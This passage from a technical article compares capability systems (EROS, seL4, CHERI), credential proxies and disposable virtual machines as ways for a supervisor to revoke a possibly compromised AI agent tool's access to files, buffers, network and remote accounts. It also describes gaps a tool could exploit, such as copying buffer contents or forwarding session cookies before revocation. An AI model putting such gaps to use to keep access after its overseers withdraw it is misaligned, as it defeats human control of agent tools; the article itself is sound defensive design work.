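2. It revokes the two badged capabilities. The kernel deletes the tool's and the helper's copies.
3. It cancels any messages with those badges that are still waiting at the endpoints. If it did this before revoking, a running tool could send them again.
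4. It lets the file service finish the PDF, then revokes the original capability for each page of the buffer.

Suspending the tool also prevents the reply, because the kernel destroys a reply capability if somebody suspends the caller, according to Grosvenor and Walker. The file service still saves the PDF but can't notify the tool. If the supervisor leaves the tool running, the reply arrives normally, even if the endpoint no longer exists. The reply can carry new capabilities only if the file service receives its requests through an endpoint capability with the grant right, so the supervisor should omit that right.

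The tool may also be waiting to send a capability to another program when the revocation begins. The kernel looks up the capability again when the receiver is ready. By then the slot is empty, so the receiver does not get the capability.

The wait in step 4 matters because the file service's page capabilities derive from the same originals as the tool's. An earlier revocation would remove the buffer while the service was reading it. It would be better for the supervisor to keep all the page capabilities and map the buffer into each program itself. The tool can then use the memory but has no capability to pass on, and the supervisor can remove the buffer from one program at a time.

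If the tool, the helper and the file service all hold copies, step 4 takes 96 deletions with large pages or 49,152 with small ones. At Blackham's limit of 332 microseconds per system call, and with an interrupt after every deletion, the revocation could take up to 43 milliseconds of kernel time with large pages and 22 seconds with small ones. Real times should be much shorter, but the difference between the page sizes is a good reason to use large pages.

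Once the revocation is complete, the supervisor can reuse the buffer, which still contains the old data.

### On CHERI, within one process

Here the supervisor, the tool, the helper and both services are compartments of one CheriBSD process. The supervisor gives the tool a sealed handle for each service, and each handle leads to a row in a table that the supervisor controls. The supervisor allocates the buffer separately so that it can free the buffer without losing anything else. The tool must not be able to make system calls itself, or it could use files and connections without the handles.

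The supervisor withdraws the services by clearing two rows. The tool's and the helper's handles stop working immediately because they lead to those same rows. A service that has already looked up its row continues with the current request.

To withdraw the buffer, the supervisor frees it and forces a sweep. This also disables the pointers that the supervisor and the file service hold. If the file service is still saving the PDF, it will fault partway through, so the supervisor should wait for it to finish or give it a separate copy. The supervisor must first copy anything it will need later.

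With Cornucopia Reloaded, the tool loses access to the buffer after the initial pause, before the sweep finishes. If the process behaved like the gRPC server that Filardo and colleagues tested, the tool would lose access after about 0.3 milliseconds, and the supervisor could reuse the memory about 86 milliseconds later. If another sweep were already running, both the loss of access and the reuse of memory would have to wait until it finished.

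The pause can also cause the kernel to cut short the file service's system call that writes the PDF to disk. The service needs to check how much it wrote and continue from there.

Any compartment that can pass the buffer's pointer to the allocator's free function can trigger this revocation. On CheriBSD, the tool itself may be able to do so. CHERIoT prevents this by also requiring the allocation capability that was used to allocate the memory.

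On a PICASSO processor, freeing the buffer would disable its pointers without a sweep, at least on a single core. Nyman and Gülmez describe this retraction as temporary, so a supervisor might be able to suspend access and restore it later, although the prototype's allocator doesn't support this.

### The three compared

In the table, M marks a measurement, C a limit calculated from a model of the processor, and R a conclusion drawn from the design. The seL4 figures are for large and small pages when the tool, the helper and the file service hold copies.

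| | EROS | seL4 | CHERI in one process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of using a service | One forwarding step per message (R) | No extra step (R) | A compartment call and a table lookup (R) |
| Cost of using memory | None once mapped (R) | None once mapped (R) | Programs up to 29.4% slower because of sweeps (M) |
| Work to revoke the services | Same for any number of copies (R) | One deletion per copy (R) | Same for any number of copies (R) |
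| Work to revoke the buffer | Grows with the mappings in use (R) | Pages × holders: 96 or 49,152 deletions (R) | Grows with all memory that may contain pointers (R) |
| Storage | 1–2 KB for extra nodes (R) | 4 KiB or 2 MiB of slots, including the originals (R) | 512 KiB of bitmap, and 64 MiB in quarantine (R) |
| Delay before the buffer is cut off | A short kernel operation (R) | At most 43 ms or 22 s of kernel time (R, from C) | About 0.3 ms after a sweep starts, for gRPC (M) |
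| Delay before the buffer is reusable | None after revocation (R) | None after revocation (R) | About 86 ms more, for gRPC (M) |
| Who loses the buffer | Tool and helper (R) | Tool, helper and file service (R) | Every compartment, including the supervisor (R) |
| Assurance | Proof of the confinement design, not the code | Proof of the C code in certain configurations | Proof of Morello's bounds rules, tests of the sweeping software |

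The delays aren't directly comparable, because the seL4 limit assumes constant interruptions on a slow processor, while the CHERI figures are averages from a modern one. EROS has no figures for this case. Shapiro reported that sending a message in EROS took about as long as in L4, but that comparison didn't involve wrappers.

### Effects that remain

Revoking the buffer doesn't remove copies of its contents. At 10 gigabytes per second, the tool could copy all 64 MiB into its own memory in about 7 milliseconds, possibly long before the supervisor detected a problem. The supervisor can also destroy the memory of the tool and the helper to remove local copies, but it can't remove a copy that the tool has sent to another machine.

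The network service may be able to discard messages it hasn't sent yet, if it records which client each one came from. Once a message has left the machine, only the receiver can decide what to do with it. An email stays in the recipient's mailbox, and reversing a payment requires a refund. Even the file service may have made changes that revocation doesn't reverse, such as replacing an earlier version of the PDF. It can restore that version only if it kept a copy.

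Remote servers also receive no notice when a tool loses a local capability. If the tool used a token to sign in to an online storage account, the server may have responded with a session cookie, which works until the server expires it. Destroying the tool's memory deletes the local copy, but if the tool sent the cookie elsewhere, whoever received it can continue the session.

### Keeping the credential in a local service

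A supervisor can revoke a tool's access to a remote account if the tool never receives the token. A local service can keep the token and add it to outgoing requests, as in IronClaw. If the tool and its helper reach that service through a capability, the supervisor can revoke the capability to cut off their access, while the token remains valid for other programs.

Miller and Shapiro argue in *Paradigm Regained* that access depends on more than which program holds which capability. Earlier analyses considered only who held what, and some concluded that capability systems couldn't revoke access. Such an analysis is incomplete for the credential service, because the tool holds a capability to the service and the service's code determines whether the token is used.

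The service has to filter replies as well as requests. If the storage site returns a session cookie or a download link that works without signing in, and the service passes it on, the tool has a credential that the supervisor can't revoke locally. The service must also block requests to create new credentials, such as access keys, or to share the folder with another account, because either would let the tool get access without the original token.

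If the service adds the token once at the start of a long connection and then lets data flow freely, revoking the tool's capability won't close the connection. The service has to close it when the supervisor withdraws access, and even then some requests may still be running on the remote server. The arrangement works best for short requests with a small set of permitted operations.

All three systems can protect the tool's capability for such a service, but so can an ordinary sandbox whose only network connection goes to a local proxy. The capability systems mainly help when several programs share the service and the supervisor wants to cut off one of them.

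### Using seL4 between processes and CHERI inside them

CHERI and seL4 protect different boundaries, so a designer could use both. Each tool would run in its own seL4 process, and CHERI would separate the libraries inside it. The supervisor could revoke the tool's services and shared pages through seL4, while the tool could use CHERI to restrict an unreliable image library. Watson, Moore and colleagues report in *CHERI* (2024) that, in early experiments, CHERI compartments reduced communication overhead by up to 90 percent compared with ordinary processes.

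CHERI pointers can't replace seL4's capabilities between processes, because they have meaning only within one address space. *Experience of running hybrid CHERI userspace on seL4* (2023) describes CheriBSD's design as a poor match for seL4, where programs have to pass capabilities between processes. In the conversion example, the tool and a helper in another process would share the buffer through seL4 page capabilities, and each would make its own CHERI pointers to it.

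The combination could also end access to the buffer without waiting for a sweep. When seL4 removes the pages from the tool's address space, the tool's pointers keep their validity tags but no longer lead to any memory. If somebody later maps new memory at the same addresses, the old pointers will work again, so the process must leave those addresses unused until a sweep has cleared the pointers.

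Programs written directly for seL4 can't do that sweep yet. The University of Cambridge's *CHERI-seL4* reports that, as of November 2026, they can have bounds on their pointers but lack the software for heap revocation and compartments. A guest operating system such as CheriBSD, running in a virtual machine on seL4, can use both.

CHERI-seL4 has two versions. A research prototype, which nobody now maintains, tried using CHERI pointers throughout the kernel and passing them in messages. The maintained version makes fewer changes to the kernel, partly to make it easier to verify. Changing all the kernel's pointers would enlarge most of its objects and invalidate the existing proofs.

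An April presentation by CHERI Alliance (2025) listed eight new platforms in the changes submitted to seL4, four for RISC-V and four for Morello. In November 2026, the main version of seL4 still didn't include these changes, and nobody had verified them. The proof in the table's seL4 column therefore doesn't automatically apply to seL4 on a CHERI processor.

CHERI Alliance's *CHERI-seL4 and CHERI-Microkit released* also describes a framework that runs ordinary C programs, CHERI C programs and Rust programs side by side. Developers define its security policy in advance, which suits a device with a fixed set of programs better than an agent whose permissions change during a task. The conversion example would need a supervisor that creates and revokes capabilities while the system runs.

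### Hardware and software for a real tool

A team that wanted to build this on CHERI would have trouble buying the computers. Watson and colleagues report roughly a thousand Morello chips, all for research and development. CHERIoT chips are closer to ordinary commercial use, but they are microcontrollers that can't run a large document converter, let alone give it a 64 MiB buffer.

Performance is less of an obstacle. Codasip's X730 processor runs CHERI code with less than 5 percent overhead, and adding CHERI increased the processor's area by less than 5 percent, according to a talk by Codasip's Carl Shaw reported in *CHERI with a Linux on top* (Edge, 2025). These are the company's figures and don't appear to include sweeps.

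Many C programs need few changes for CHERI. Moving the KDE desktop to Morello meant changing only 0.02 percent of its code. Language runtimes and compilers that generate code while a program runs are harder to adapt, according to Edge, and agent tools often depend on them to run Python or JavaScript. In August 2025, developers had just started running a Linux 6.16 kernel with CHERI pointers throughout, and work on compartments for Linux was beginning.

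seL4 runs on ordinary processors, so hardware isn't the problem there. But a converter written for Linux expects Linux's files, processes and network connections. To divide such a program into seL4 processes, developers have to understand its structure, decide where to separate it, move each part and build the communication between them. *CHERI-seL4*, an article that promotes CHERI as an easier alternative, lists these steps and questions whether the work is always feasible. That is a fair concern for a large converter, though less so for a small file or credential service.

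Running Linux as a guest avoids most of this work. The supervisor and services run directly on seL4, and the converter runs unchanged in a virtual machine. The University of Cambridge has demonstrated CheriBSD and CHERI-Linux guests side by side on a Morello board, a project it describes as early research.

Revocation is less precise, however, when the tool runs in a Linux guest. seL4 can withdraw the whole guest's access to the file service, but the guest's kernel controls which programs inside it can use a file. If the tool and helper share a guest, seL4 can't cut off one without the other, so the supervisor has to give each its own guest to control them separately. Linux may also have cached the files in the guest's memory, where the tool can still read them after seL4 withdraws access.

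### Or end the virtual machine

If each tool already has its own virtual machine, the supervisor can shut that machine down. This closes the tool's open files, frees its memory and ends its child processes together, and also stops the helper if it runs there. The supervisor needs no list of capabilities and doesn't have to wait for a sweep. It can then start a clean machine with access only to the files that still need converting.

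As in the other designs, the file service should finish or discard the PDF before the supervisor reuses the shared buffer. The supervisor must also shut down any virtual machine that received data or credentials from the tool. It must not restart the tool from a saved state that contains an old token or the malicious document.

How much work a restart loses depends mostly on the tool. If the converter saves each PDF when it finishes, a restart loses at most the document in progress. Restarting a browser with several signed-in sessions, or a program that has spent twenty minutes loading data, would lose much more. Starting the new machine also takes time, but an agent may already wait several seconds for the model to choose its next action.

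The supervisor can sometimes cut off access without ending the machine. The host carries the machine's network traffic and may provide its files, so it can block either while the tool continues with what it has. This covers the most common reason to intervene, which is to stop a suspicious tool from sending data out. A block applies to everything in the machine, so it works best with one tool per machine.

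For a converter built for Linux, a disposable virtual machine with a separate credential service is the more practical choice in 2026. seL4 is worth the extra work if the tool must keep running after losing part of its access, or if a mistake in a conventional hypervisor would be too dangerous. CHERI is more useful inside the tool, where it can contain a faulty library that shares memory with code that should keep running.
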